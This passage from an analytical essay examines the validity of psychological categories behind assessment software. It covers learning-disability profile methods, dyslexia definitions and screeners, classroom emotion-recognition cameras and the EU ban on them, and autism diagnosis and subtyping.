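Francis, Fletcher and colleagues (2005) found the same instability in real children. In a long-running Connecticut study, 39% of the children labelled as having a learning disability in Grade 3 had changed group by Grade 5. Some may have caught up in those two years, but groups in simulated data were unstable too. Definitions that ignored IQ and used only a cut-off for low achievement had the same problem. Most population studies find that reading ability follows a normal distribution, with no "zone of rarity" between poor readers and the rest, so any cut-off will separate children with very similar reading ability.

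Simple subtraction also favours children with high IQs. Suppose IQ and reading scores correlate 0.60. Children with an IQ of 130 will then average 118 in reading, because scores on a second test tend to be closer to the mean. Their average gap is already 12 points, so a child in this group could reach a 15-point cutoff with a reading score of 115, which is well above average. Children with an IQ of 85 will average 91 in reading, and a child in that group would need a score of 70 or below to qualify. Some states and researchers could correct for this with a better formula, but the correction would not solve the problem of children near the cutoff.

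### Profiles and the software that computes them

The most popular of the "alternative" procedures looks for a pattern of strengths and weaknesses rather than a single gap. To fit the pattern, a child must have one or more weak mental abilities, a related weakness in schoolwork, and otherwise normal abilities. A typical case might be a child who reads badly and has trouble processing speech sounds but reasons as well as other children of the same age.

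Beaujean and colleagues describe the version US schools use most, dual discrepancy/consistency. The psychologist first confirms that the child has a low score on an achievement test, then rules out other main causes, such as poor eyesight or limited English. The psychologist then tests broad abilities, including short-term memory, auditory processing and processing speed, and has to enter the scores into X-BASS, a program that the method's developers sell. A school team makes the final decision about special education.

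X-BASS applies formulas and, as far as its published criteria show, contains no machine learning. The program calculates two composite scores and checks that the child's general ability is at least average. It also checks that the weak ability and the weak school subject are both unusually far below the second composite, and that the two weaknesses match. The formulas for the composites are proprietary, so a parent or another psychologist would find the result hard to check.

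The calculation can also make scores look more precise than they are. X-BASS requires every score to be on the IQ scale, but some tests report scores on a coarser scale with an average of 10. A score of 8 on that scale could correspond to a score from 88 to 92 on the IQ scale. Because the method treats scores below 90 as weaknesses, the same performance could count as a weakness or as average.

The developers advise against relying only on cut-offs. In one of their examples, a girl called Amanda scores 89 for maths fluency, and they use clinical judgment to count this as a strength. Beaujean and colleagues reply that if judgment can override the criteria, the method can be used to form hypotheses about a child but not to confirm a disability.

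### Tests of the profile method

Simulations are useful for testing these methods because researchers generate the data and know which simulated children have the profile. *Cognitive Discrepancy Models for Specific Learning Disabilities Identification* (Taylor, Miciak and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2012 simulation in which Stuebing and colleagues tested three versions of the method. Negative results were almost always correct, but this was easy to achieve because few of the simulated children had the profile. The median positive predictive value, the share of positive results that were correct, was 22%, with a range of 1% to 56%. Even if such profiles exist, most of the children these methods identify may not have one.

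Taylor and colleagues ran a larger simulation of a version called concordance/discordance. They simulated two psychologists giving a child the same ability tests but different, closely related achievement tests. They tried 72,738 combinations of test reliability and correlation, with 10,000 simulated children in each. Overall agreement was high, again because most children did not show the profile on either set of tests. But when one set identified a child, the other identified the same child only about 33% to 59% of the time.

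Studies of real pupils gave similar results. In 2015, Miciak and colleagues examined second graders who had not responded well to extra reading lessons. Changing only the achievement tests reduced agreement about who had a disability to a kappa of 0.29. A 2014 study by some of the same researchers compared two versions of the method on struggling middle-school pupils and found kappas between −0.04 and 0.31. In three of four comparisons, agreement was statistically no better than chance. Whether a child was identified as having a learning disability could depend on which version the psychologist used.

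Two studies ran standardisation data from a widely used test battery through the developers' own programs. *Classification agreement analysis of Cross-Battery Assessment* (Kranzler, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) used an earlier program and found an average sensitivity of 21%, a specificity of 92% and a positive predictive value of 34%. *Further Examination of a Critical Assumption Underlying the Dual-Discrepancy/Consistency Approach* (Kranzler, Gilbert and colleagues, 2019) used X-BASS with three samples of 300 children and adolescents and also found low sensitivity and positive predictive value. Both studies tested whether weak abilities and weak schoolwork occur together as the theory predicts, and found that they mostly did not. Neither study compared the software with an independent diagnosis.

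One reply from supporters is that children with dyslexia tend to have uneven profiles, which *The Use of Cognitive Tests in the Assessment of Dyslexia* considers well established. Even if that is true on average, it doesn't follow that a particular child with an uneven profile has dyslexia. Fletcher and colleagues add that children with severe reading problems tend to have flatter profiles, because abilities such as vocabulary and awareness of speech sounds are correlated and often weak together. A rule that requires unevenness could therefore exclude the children who most need help.

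Supporters of the profile method also object to the alternatives. The Learning Disabilities Association of America's *LDA White Paper on IDEA Evaluation Criteria for SLD* (2022) reports a specialist panel's conclusion that neither an IQ gap nor a failure to respond to teaching is enough by itself to identify a disability. The paper acknowledges that the panel was not a random sample of experts, but many critics of the profile method agree with this conclusion. Fletcher and colleagues favour identifying disabilities by low achievement combined with a poor response to good teaching, and accept that this still requires choosing a cut-off.

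Perhaps the best reply is that psychologists don't use test scores alone, but also talk to teachers, observe the child and check whether earlier help worked. Maki, Kranzler and Moody (2022), in *Dual discrepancy/consistency pattern of strengths and weaknesses method of specific learning disability*, tested this by giving 343 school psychologists written cases that included such information. When all the information clearly indicated a disability, 97.5% of their decisions were correct by the method's own criteria. Across all the cases, 65.6% were correct, and psychologists with more experience of the method did worse. The study therefore measures how consistently psychologists apply the method and doesn't test whether the method is right.

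Fletcher and colleagues found little evidence that the profile helps teachers choose what to do. For example, training children to notice the sounds in words improves that skill but not their reading, unless the training also involves letters. When the US Department of Education issued the regulations, it similarly commented that in many cases these assessments "simply add to the testing burden". Beaujean and colleagues also note that the developers wrote most of the publications supporting the method and profit when schools adopt it. This is a good reason to give more weight to independent tests, though it doesn't make the method wrong.

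### The argument over dyslexia

A similar dispute concerns dyslexia itself. In their 2014 book *The Dyslexia Debate*, Elliott and Grigorenko argued that there is no meaningful way to pick out a dyslexic group among people who struggle to decode words. Elliott went further in 2020, claiming that no defensible treatment suits dyslexic readers better than other poor readers, so a diagnostic assessment has no value. In his view, schools should help people with their difficulties without first trying to label some of them as dyslexic. Carroll, Holden and colleagues summarise both arguments in *Toward a consensus on dyslexia*.

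Elliott's argument is compatible with some people finding reading extremely hard and with learning difficulties differing from one another. Fletcher and colleagues report that children with reading problems and children with maths problems differ in their cognitive skills and in the teaching that helps them. Elliott disputes a further division among poor readers. One common way of making that division uses the gap between IQ and reading ability, and his case against it is supported by evidence that the gap does not predict who responds to teaching.

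Carroll and colleagues reply that Elliott concentrates on reading and neglects spelling, which often remains difficult for people with dyslexia. They also think that a child would lose a label based only on current reading scores once their reading improved, even though clinicians and parents report that such children often fall behind again when extra support stops. They maintain that not all poor readers are dyslexic. Wagner, Zirps and colleagues likewise distinguish poor readers who read about as well as their language skills and other schoolwork would predict from those who read unexpectedly badly.

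This last reply still relies on comparing two sets of scores, each with its own error, to define "unexpectedly". Wagner and colleagues use the comparison to estimate how common dyslexia is, where errors matter less than in deciding about one child. The other replies give reasons to assess spelling and to keep supporting children who improve. But to refute Elliott's practical argument, they would need to identify a way of teaching that works for dyslexic children and not for other poor readers, and none of them does.

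### Two definitions from 2025

Carroll and colleagues tried to settle the definition of dyslexia with a Delphi study, in which experts rate statements anonymously, see how others responded and then rate revised versions. Of the 71 people who agreed to take part, 58 answered the first round and 57 the second. The researchers began with 55 statements, some drawn from Elliott and Grigorenko's book. They generally accepted a statement if at least 80% of respondents agreed with it, and ended up with 42.

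The resulting definition, published in February 2025, describes dyslexia as a set of processing difficulties that affect learning to read and spell. These difficulties lie on a continuum. Trouble processing speech sounds is the most common underlying problem but doesn't explain every case. The role of intelligence was controversial, and the organisers discussed it further with a smaller group. They concluded that a gap between intellectual ability and literacy may be a sign of dyslexia but is neither necessary nor sufficient for a diagnosis.

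This carefully summarises expert opinion, but expert agreement is not evidence that the category is valid. About 73% of the panel came from England, and it included specialist assessors and leaders of dyslexia organisations, who were unlikely to conclude that the label is useless. The panel did agree that everyone who struggles with literacy should get targeted help, which is much of what Elliott wants.

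The International Dyslexia Association, an influential American group, revised its definition of dyslexia in October 2025. Its *2025 Dyslexia Definition Project* (2025) defines dyslexia by difficulty with word reading or spelling that persists despite teaching that works for a child's peers. The association dropped a phrase about other cognitive abilities from its 2002 definition because the phrase had encouraged people to use IQ gaps and cognitive profiles without good evidence. Under the current ICD, however, a person's reading is still expected to be below the level their intellectual ability would suggest.

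The association also states that there is no clear division between people with dyslexia and other readers, and leaves the cut-off to practitioners, researchers and policymakers. It would prefer to compare children with national or state norms, but it uses classmates as the benchmark because a large share of pupils in underperforming schools could otherwise be labelled dyslexic. This is understandable, but it could mean that the same child counts as dyslexic at one school and not at another.

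The National Center on Improving Literacy's *Reading the Room* (2026) warns against treating every struggling reader as dyslexic, or diagnosing dyslexia from cognitive tests, family history or brain scans alone. It predicts that advocates will still have to press for cut-offs. A company that makes screening software can't wait for those cut-offs, because the software has to flag some children and not others.

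### Screeners that use eye movements or games

According to Education Week (2025), 34 US states require schools to screen young children for dyslexia, and the new definition may affect how some of them do it. Many screeners are short tests of letters and sounds, but some companies now use machine learning. Lexplore records children's eye movements as they read from a screen, and Dytective has children play short language games. Such software looks for patterns that distinguish groups of children already sorted by a reading test or a diagnosis.

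If a developer uses old diagnoses as training labels, the software could learn the rules behind them, including rules that researchers have since rejected. Psychologists who required a gap between IQ and reading scores, for instance, would have diagnosed fewer of the poor readers who had low IQs. The International Dyslexia Association also objects to refusing the diagnosis to children who face poverty or are learning in a second language, which still happens in some places. Those children would appear in the training data as not dyslexic, however badly they read.

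If the developer uses reading scores instead, the software is predicting something that a teacher could measure directly. This is a particular problem for eye tracking, which works only once a child can read a little. Unusual eye movements may also just show that the text is hard for the child. RTI Action Network's article argues that testing speech-sound processing is worthwhile before formal reading lessons, because it helps predict later difficulty, but that measuring word reading is enough afterwards. A game for five-year-olds could therefore add information that a reading test can't yet provide, but software for eight-year-olds would have to do better than asking the child to read a list of words aloud.

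Developers can also make a screener look better by testing it only on very poor and very good readers. These children are easy to tell apart, but the table of true gaps shows that most mistakes involve children near the cut-off. A fair test would include every child in an ordinary class.

Even then, the share of flags that are right would depend on where officials drew the line. Carroll and colleagues report that estimates of how many people have dyslexia range from about 5% to 20%, depending on the cut-off. Imagine a screener with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, used on 1,000 pupils. If 5% of them have dyslexia, it will correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95, so 32% of its flags will be right. If 20% have dyslexia, it will correctly flag 180 and wrongly flag 80, and 69% will be right. (In practice, moving the cut-off would probably change the sensitivity and specificity too.)

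A wrong flag does less harm if it leads only to extra teaching. Carroll and colleagues recommend something like this for young children, with schools first sorting them by risk, then teaching them and monitoring their progress, and assessing them more fully only if they respond poorly. But a flag can help only if it changes what happens next. A school district could test whether the software's flags help by randomly assigning some schools to use the software and others to use a short reading test, giving both groups the same budget for extra lessons, and comparing how well the children read a year or two later.

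## Software that reads pupils' emotions from their faces

Teachers often look at pupils' faces to judge how a lesson is going. Some schools have tried software that does this with a camera and reports an emotion, such as "sad", or a score for attention. A camera can record how a face moves, but psychologists have disagreed for decades over how much those movements reveal about a person's feelings.

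### Cameras on laptops and above blackboards

The Hong Kong start-up Find Solution AI launched its learning platform, 4 Little Trees, in 2017. According to CNN (2021), pupils do tests and homework on it while the camera on their computer or tablet tracks points on their faces. The software identifies emotions including happiness, sadness, anger, surprise and fear. It also records marks and answering times, predicts grades and reports on each pupil's motivation. In the year to February 2021, the number of Hong Kong schools using it grew from 34 to 83. It cost $10 to $49 per pupil for each course.

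Viola Lam, the founder, told CNN that the emotion recognition was 85% accurate and that pupils who used the platform did 10% better in exams. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing who decided what the pupils were really feeling. The improvement in exams, if that figure is right, may have nothing to do with emotion recognition, because the platform also sets practice questions aimed at gaps in each pupil's knowledge.

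In 2022 Intel and Classroom Technologies, which sells a virtual classroom that runs on Zoom, announced a similar system for online lessons. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Intel claimed the system could detect whether students were bored, distracted or confused from their faces and how they used the lesson materials. Dancey, a lecturer at the University of Illinois Chicago, doubted that this would work, because undergraduates rarely show on their faces that they don't understand. Dancey asks them to write down their "muddiest point", the idea they are still struggling with. Intel also promotes emotion detection in ViewSonic's classroom display software, saying it will let teachers gauge pupils' mood, interest and understanding at a glance.

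The best-known deployment in an ordinary classroom was at Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School in eastern China, which made headlines in 2018 for using a system made by the surveillance company Hikvision. Sixth Tone's *Pilot Programs Are Spying on Kids in the Classroom* (2019) reports that a camera above the blackboard sorted behaviour into six types, such as reading, writing and lying on the desk. It also classified faces as neutral, happy, sad, disappointed, angry, scared or surprised. The software combined these results into a score for each pupil, which appeared on a screen on the classroom wall. A larger screen in the hallway showed each class's attention level so the whole school could compare classes.

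The school later stopped evaluating facial expressions, and its vice-principal told Sixth Tone that pupils would lose points only for lying on their desks. At another school, near Beijing, a rival system from Hanwang analysed the class once a second. Most pupils did not know what the camera was for. The principal called the system "not very useful" and said the school had it only because a former pupil who worked for Hanwang supplied it free.

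### From a face to an emotion word

The software first has to find a face in the picture. Some products then describe the face's movements using the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. The system gives each visible movement a number. For example, 4 is a lowered brow, 6 is raised cheeks and 12 is lip corners pulled upwards. The codes do not refer to emotions, so a person can use them without believing that a scowl means anger.

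A second set of rules turns the codes into emotions. In one common version, codes 6 and 12 together mean happiness, while anger is a lowered brow with raised upper eyelids, tightened lower lids and tightened lips (4, 5, 7 and 23). The software may repeat this several times a second and average the results, or combine them with other data, such as whether the pupil is typing, to produce an engagement score. Gizmodo's *Emotion-Tracking Software Could Ding Your Kid for Looking Bored in Math* describes Intel's system as combining data in this way.

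Computers are fairly good at coding facial movements. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that automated coding agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time on well-lit, posed pictures taken from the front. In a 2017 competition using everyday images, accuracy fell below 83%. Newer vision models probably do better, and more training data should help with poor lighting and odd angles. But even perfect coding would establish only that a pupil had lowered their brow, and inferring anger from that depends on psychology.

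Many systems skip the codes and learn emotion words directly from labelled faces, so it matters who supplied the labels. Privacy International's *Psychologist-trained emotion detection software* says that Intel had psychologists label the emotions they could detect in videos of real classrooms. A research model from Google, Hume AI and others learned from 342,546 ratings of YouTube clips. The raters were English speakers in India, who selected every expression category that seemed to fit. In both cases the labels came from onlookers rather than from the people in the videos.

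An accuracy figure based on such labels therefore measures how often the software agrees with onlookers, who may all misread the same quiet pupil in the same way. Pascale Fung, an AI researcher in Hong Kong, told CNN that people are bad at reading faces and that machines should become better than the average person. That is a reasonable goal, but a developer who scores the software against people's guesses can't tell whether it reads faces better than they do.

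The faces in the training data may also differ from those in a classroom. Few datasets come from real lessons, according to Wang, Wang and colleagues in *Enhancing real-time facial emotion recognition in classrooms via Attention-ResNet optimization*. Software that learned from clear or exaggerated expressions can misread a face at rest. A camera designed for shops classified Sixth Tone's 25-year-old reporter as an angry woman of 40. When a sales manager suggested a bigger smile, the result changed to a happy woman of 25, but the reporter had to keep smiling to stop it from changing back.

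### Basic emotions and how often the face shows them

The theory behind most of these products is that a few basic emotions each have their own facial expression, which people everywhere make and recognise. Charles Darwin proposed something similar in 1872, and Ekman developed the modern version from the 1960s onwards, with six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Ekman also held that people do not always show what they feel, because every culture has "display rules" about when to hide or exaggerate an emotion.

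Some of Ekman's evidence came from the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, who had little contact with the West. In one study, Ekman read them short stories and asked them to make the face they would make if they were the person in the story. American students then watched videos of nine of the Fore and chose which of six emotions each face showed. The students picked the intended emotion 73% of the time for happiness, 51% for anger, 27% for surprise and 18% for fear. Guessing would give about 17%.

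These faces were posed, but a school camera needs to work on spontaneous ones. Barrett and colleagues reviewed what people's faces do when they feel an emotion. In a meta-analysis of 76 studies, people made the expected face in an average of 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% for individual emotions. These rates were usually above chance, but a camera looking for the expected face would miss most episodes. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, put the average at 13% when they counted only studies of full expressions.

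The figures for children are no better. In one study that Barrett and colleagues describe, researchers filmed families at home for four days and picked out situations likely to make a child angry, such as bickering with a sibling or being told to do homework. In those situations, the children raised their voices 42% of the time, whined 21% and scowled only 16.2%. The researchers pointed out that a parent can ignore a scowl more easily than a whine.

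The software also has to avoid reporting emotions that pupils don't feel. Most studies do not report how often people make the expected face without feeling the emotion, but the examples in the review are not encouraging. When researchers held down one-year-olds' arms to make them angry, 24% made the "anger" face and 54% made the "surprise" face. When a masked stranger approached, 13% made the "fear" face and 37% made the "joy" face. Adults smile for many reasons besides happiness, such as to show friendliness or submission.

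An invented example shows why it matters how often pupils scowl when they are not angry. Suppose a pupil is angry in 100 of 5,000 moments at school, scowls in 22% of those, and scowls in 3% of the rest, perhaps while concentrating or squinting at the board. That makes 22 angry scowls and 147 that are not angry. If the software detects scowls perfectly and reads each one as anger, only 13% of its "angry" readings will be right.

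The evidence on whether facial expressions of emotion are universal is patchy. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured the spontaneous facial expressions of people in small, remote societies during emotional events. Researchers have mostly asked such people to name the emotion in a photograph, and agreement tends to be much higher when they choose from a short list than when they use their own words. The Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea and the Māori of New Zealand read the wide-eyed, gasping "fear" face as anger or a threat.

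Barrett and colleagues concluded that nobody can confidently infer anger from a scowl or happiness from a smile, and that technology described as doing so actually detects facial movements. They think the meaning of a facial movement depends heavily on the person and the situation, so software that followed one person across many situations and also measured voice, posture and surroundings might eventually do better.

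Supporters of basic emotion theory read the same figures differently. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply to Durán and Fernández-Dols, calculates that the link between emotions and expected faces is larger than 76% of the average effects reported by meta-analyses in personality and social psychology. This is a fair defence of the theory, because psychologists would normally take a link of that size seriously. It is a much weaker defence of the products, because an effect that is large by the standards of psychology can still be too weak to support a judgement about one child on one afternoon. Display rules, the social norms about showing emotion, don't help the products either. They can explain why a bored pupil looks interested out of politeness, but the software would still misread that pupil.

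### Richer patterns, and what they would rescue

Other researchers think that both sides have focused too much on six emotions. *Mapping the Passions*, published alongside the 2019 review, proposes studying a much larger range of feelings and expressions, and using the data to determine how many kinds there are. The psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner have since used machine learning to apply this approach on a very large scale.

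*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) analysed six million online videos from 144 countries and found that the associations between expressions and contexts were 70% the same across 12 regions of the world. This is good evidence that people do not move their faces arbitrarily. But nobody could ask the people in the videos what they felt, and the software that classified their expressions was trained on onlookers' ratings.

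*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024) is more relevant to schools. The researchers asked 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela to photograph themselves copying expressions and to rate what each one meant. Of the 28 kinds of expression the researchers found, 21 had much the same meaning in all six countries. These included boredom, concentration and confusion, which teachers care about more than disgust or fear. But the study measured what a face conveys to other people, and the researchers say they did not set out to discover which movements prove that someone has a feeling.

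In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) compared people's faces with their reported feelings. Participants watched short, emotive videos, recorded their reactions by webcam and reported what they felt, which produced 45,231 recordings. The researchers then used the faces to predict the average feeling each video evoked. When they averaged everyone's reactions, the predictions correlated 0.70 with reported feelings in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. When they used one person's recording, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.14, which means the predictions accounted for about 7% and 2% of the variation in reported feelings.

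The difference between the two sets of results matters for what a company could honestly sell. One face reveals little, partly because people react so differently to the same thing, but these differences tend to cancel out in a group. By the study's own formula, averaging 30 American recordings would capture about 84% of the consistent variation in expression, compared with 14.5% for one. Software might therefore be able to show a teacher which parts of a recorded lesson amused or confused a class, without naming any pupil, but it could not reliably show that a particular pupil was sad on a given day.

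Even the version for whole classes would need its own test. The participants were mostly adults, the researchers had chosen the videos to provoke strong reactions, and the instructions told people to use their faces expressively. A lesson on fractions is unlikely to produce such clear results. Expressions were also much less intense in Japan than in North America and Europe, and a model trained in one country did badly in the other until the researchers adjusted for this. Without a similar adjustment, software could report that a reserved pupil feels less than a lively one. (Cowen and several of the other researchers work at Hume AI, which develops software that interprets expressions, so they have a commercial interest in the approach. They nevertheless reported the weak results for individuals plainly.)

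### Engagement as a second disputed construct

Companies can avoid some of the argument over emotions by selling a measure of engagement or attention. But engagement is also a construct, and researchers disagree about its boundaries. *School Engagement*, a widely used 2004 review by Fredricks, Blumenfeld and Paris, divides it into three parts: what pupils do, how they feel about school, and how much mental effort they put into understanding. Posture and gaze don't reliably show mental effort, since a pupil can watch the teacher while thinking about lunch or stare out of the window while working out a proof.

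A camera mostly records pupils' outward behaviour. He Shanyun, an education researcher at Zhejiang University, gave Sixth Tone the examples of a pupil whose head is down because they are looking for a pen and two pupils who are talking about the teacher's question. Software that recorded these pupils as distracted would be wrong, even though it had correctly detected their posture or talking. Labels from psychologists who watched the same silent video would not necessarily fix this, since the psychologists would also have to guess.

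Pupils who know about the score can also change the behaviour it measures. One pupil at Hangzhou No. 11 said classmates no longer dared to nap or yawn in lessons, and put their effort into staying awake, then collapsed on their desks and slept through the breaks. Their attention scores may well have risen, but that would not mean they were more engaged. Zhang Haopeng, a manager at Hanwang, replied to this sort of objection that a pupil who pretends to listen for eight hours a day may develop a real habit of listening. That is possible, and a school could check by looking at what the pupils learn.

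Campbell and Fiske's requirement of discriminant validity also suggests that an engagement score should predict learning better than simpler measures do, such as whether a pupil answered the last question correctly or how long the answer took. 4 Little Trees already records both, so its developers could test whether the camera adds anything by trying to predict pupils' later marks with and without the facial data. In an ordinary classroom, the simplest comparison is with the teacher's own observations. The principal of the school with Hanwang's system did not see why a teacher standing in front of a class would need AI to notice that somebody was asleep.

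### Microsoft's withdrawal and the European ban

Microsoft once sold emotion recognition software to any developer. Barrett and colleagues quote the company's claim that the emotions it detected were "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature, along with tools that guessed a person's age and gender. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, doubts about whether the inferences hold across regions and groups of people, and privacy concerns. Microsoft immediately stopped offering the feature to new customers and gave existing ones a year to stop using it. It kept the technology for some accessibility uses, such as an app that describes the surroundings to blind people.

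The European Union went further with its AI Act, which since 2 February 2025 has banned the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble gives two main justifications. The first is "the limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" of such systems. Reliability, specificity and generalisability are three of the four standards by which Barrett and colleagues had judged the research. The second is that schools and employers have power over the people they watch, so an intrusive system could lead to unfair treatment.

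The second justification would still apply if the science improved. A perfectly accurate emotion detector might be worse than an inaccurate one for a pupil who does not want the teacher to know they are upset. The ban therefore rests on more than doubts about the category's validity, and new evidence from researchers such as Cowen and Keltner would address only part of the case for it.

The ban covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the way a person walks. It doesn't cover software that guesses a pupil's mood from the wording of an essay. The Act also distinguishes emotions from physical states such as pain and tiredness, and allows a system to detect an obvious movement, such as a smile, as long as it doesn't infer a feeling from it. A company could therefore sell a school software that counts smiles, but not software that uses them to score happiness.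 Barrett and colleagues draw a similar distinction between facial movements and the emotions people infer from them.

The European Commission's guidelines on the Act, published in February 2025, state that a school may not use emotion recognition to infer pupils' interest or attention. A company could otherwise argue that attention is not an emotion. The guidelines do allow a school to track where students look during an online exam, since this need not involve emotion. Under the guidelines, a language-learning app with emotion recognition is legal if people choose to use it at home, but banned if a school requires it. Their reading of the medical exception is narrow and does not cover monitoring pupils' general wellbeing. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

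National authorities enforce the ban. Since August 2025 they have been able to fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Several countries missed that month's deadline for naming their authorities, so enforcement began unevenly. The ban also has no force over a school in Hong Kong, Hangzhou or Chicago. (Other AI systems in education, such as those that mark exams, have separate duties under the Act.)

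### Glasses that teach emotion words

A similar technology has had a better result in therapy for autistic children. Some of these children find it hard to read other people's faces, and therapists often teach them with photographs or cartoons of standard expressions. According to Barrett and colleagues, this training does not carry over well to real life. Stanford researchers tried to teach the skill during ordinary conversation instead, with a system called Superpower Glass.

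The child wears Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a small camera and display, connected to a phone. When the child looks towards someone's face, the software classifies the expression and gives a cue, such as a word or a cartoon face. The software uses eight categories: the six basic emotions, contempt and neutral. Families can also play games in which the child guesses what a parent is expressing or gets the parent to make a certain face.

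Voss and colleagues tested the glasses in a randomised trial published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2019. They recruited 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12 who were already receiving behavioural therapy, and assigned 40 to use the glasses as well and 31 to continue with therapy alone. Families in the first group were supposed to use the glasses at home for 20 minutes, four times a week, for six weeks.

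The children with glasses gained 4.58 points more than the others on the socialisation section of the Vineland scales, which measure everyday skills by asking parents about them. The scale has a standard deviation of 15, so the difference was about 0.3 standard deviations. Results on the other three main measures also favoured the glasses, but none reached the significance threshold the researchers had set to account for testing four measures.

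This is better evidence than exists for any of the school products, because the researchers randomly assigned the children and measured something other than the software's agreement with a label. But it doesn't show why the children improved. The parents knew which group their child was in, and the measure that improved was based on their answers. The children with the glasses also got an extra 80 minutes a week of face-to-face games with a parent, which the control group did not. If those games caused the gain, the emotion labels may have contributed nothing. Researchers could test this by giving a control group the same games with glasses that displayed no emotions.

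The glasses depend less on basic emotion theory than a classroom camera does. A child benefits from learning that most people will read a certain face as "angry", even if the person is only concentrating, and work by Brooks and colleagues suggests that such shared meanings exist. The parent is also there to correct mistakes. A teacher told that a pupil was angry for 12% of the lesson has no such check, and may treat the figure as a fact about the pupil.

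The product's later history has been less impressive than the trial. Cognoa, a company founded by the project's leader, Dennis Wall of Stanford, licensed the technology. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration gave the technology a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review of a promising device but isn't approval. Google stopped selling Glass in 2023. Wall's group has also developed a phone game, Guess What?, in which a parent holds the phone to their forehead and the child acts out whatever appears on the screen, including emotions. The phone films the child, and the researchers have used some of these videos to train new emotion-recognition software.

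## Devices that help diagnose autism

Autism is better established than most psychological categories that software uses. Both diagnostic manuals list it, it runs strongly in families, and specialists usually agree about who has it. Researchers have also tested autism diagnostic products more carefully than cry translators or classroom cameras, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed two of the autism products. But researchers disagree about where autism ends and whether it is one condition, and any device that gives a result of "autism" or "not autism" depends on the answers to both questions.

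### One diagnosis for very different people

Clinicians diagnose autism from behaviour. Under the DSM, a person must have lasting difficulties with social communication and also restricted or repetitive behaviour, such as intense interests, a need for sameness or unusual reactions to sounds. The signs must go back to early childhood and interfere with daily life. This definition can fit both a lawyer who finds every meeting exhausting and a teenager who doesn't speak and needs help to wash.

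Until 2013 the DSM divided what it now calls autism spectrum disorder into several diagnoses. One, Asperger's disorder, was for people whose early language and general mental development had not been delayed. The DSM-5 merged the diagnoses, largely because clinicians could not tell them apart consistently. *A Multisite Study of the Clinical Diagnosis of Different Autism Spectrum Disorders* (Catherine Lord et al., 2012) compared the diagnoses of 2,102 young people at 12 university clinics. The diagnosis a person received depended heavily on the clinic, although scores on standard assessments were similar across clinics.

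Merging the separate autism diagnoses into one removed boundaries that nobody could draw reliably, but the broader label is less informative about any one person. Thibaut (2026), in *To categorise or not to categorise*, notes that two children with the same diagnosis may need quite different support, and that many studies exclude children who have a second condition. Such children are common. Among 140 young people with autism at one specialised programme, 76% had also met the criteria for ADHD at some point.

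Some researchers and parents want to divide the spectrum again. In 2021 a commission for *The Lancet* proposed the term "profound autism" for people aged eight or over who need an adult available around the clock, usually because they have a severe intellectual disability or very little language. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that this describes about 27% of autistic eight-year-olds. Supporters argue that research and services neglect these children. Many autistic critics reply that the term writes people off, and that clinicians can already record an intellectual disability or language impairment alongside autism. The critics are right that the definition doesn't identify a separate condition. But the commission proposed an administrative term rather than a new diagnosis, so the fairer test is whether it gets more help to the people it describes. (Supporters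 of "pathological demand avoidance" would add a different subdivision.)

Two large studies in 2025 looked for divisions in genetic data. *Decomposition of phenotypic heterogeneity in autism reveals underlying genetic programs*, by Litman, Sauerwald and colleagues, used a statistical model to sort 5,392 autistic children into four groups based on reports of 239 traits. The largest group (37%) had social and behavioural difficulties without developmental delay, the second (34%) had milder difficulties of all kinds, the third (19%) had developmental delays, and the smallest (10%) had severe difficulties of all kinds. The researchers then examined the children's DNA, which the model had not used. The smallest group had the most damaging new mutations, while children in the third group were more likely to carry rare inherited variants.

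This is the kind of outside evidence that Cronbach and Meehl wanted, since the DNA could easily have shown no difference between the groups. But it does not yet establish that the groups are four separate conditions. The researchers chose four partly because that number was easy to interpret. The genetic differences are also between group averages, so a DNA test can't assign a particular child to a group.

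The other study, *Polygenic and developmental profiles of autism differ by age at diagnosis* by Zhang, Warrier and colleagues, found two overlapping sets of common genetic variants. One was associated with an early diagnosis, and the other with a later diagnosis and a higher risk of ADHD and mental health problems. The genetic correlation between them was only 0.38. But common variants accounted for only about 11% of the variation in age at diagnosis, so they don't sharply divide autistic people into two groups either. The finding matters for the devices because companies have developed and tested them on young children. If autism diagnosed at 14 is partly a different condition, good results in toddlers are weak evidence that a device can detect it.

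### Rising diagnoses in England

In England, the dispute over autism's boundaries has become one about public services. The government commissioned a review of demand for mental health, ADHD and autism services, which the psychologist Peter Fonagy and two vice-chairs delivered on 9 October 2026. *Independent review into prevalence and support for mental health conditions* (Fonagy, Baird and Wessely, 2026) stresses that having some autistic traits is not the same as having a diagnosable condition, which depends on how severe and persistent the traits are and how much they impair a person's life.

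Hits Radio's *ADHD and autism review finds risk of overdiagnosis* reports that population estimates of autism have stayed broadly stable, at about 1.2% of young people, while demand for services has risen sharply. More than 254,000 people had an open autism referral in December 2025. Much of this rise could come from clinicians identifying people they used to miss, but that alone should not push diagnoses above the true rate. According to Patient Safety Learning's *ADHD and autism at risk of over-diagnosis, says government review* (2026), diagnoses of ADHD and autism now appear to exceed the expected number in some younger age groups. The reviewers wrote that they "cannot conclude that overdiagnosis is occurring at scale", but they thought the risk was growing.

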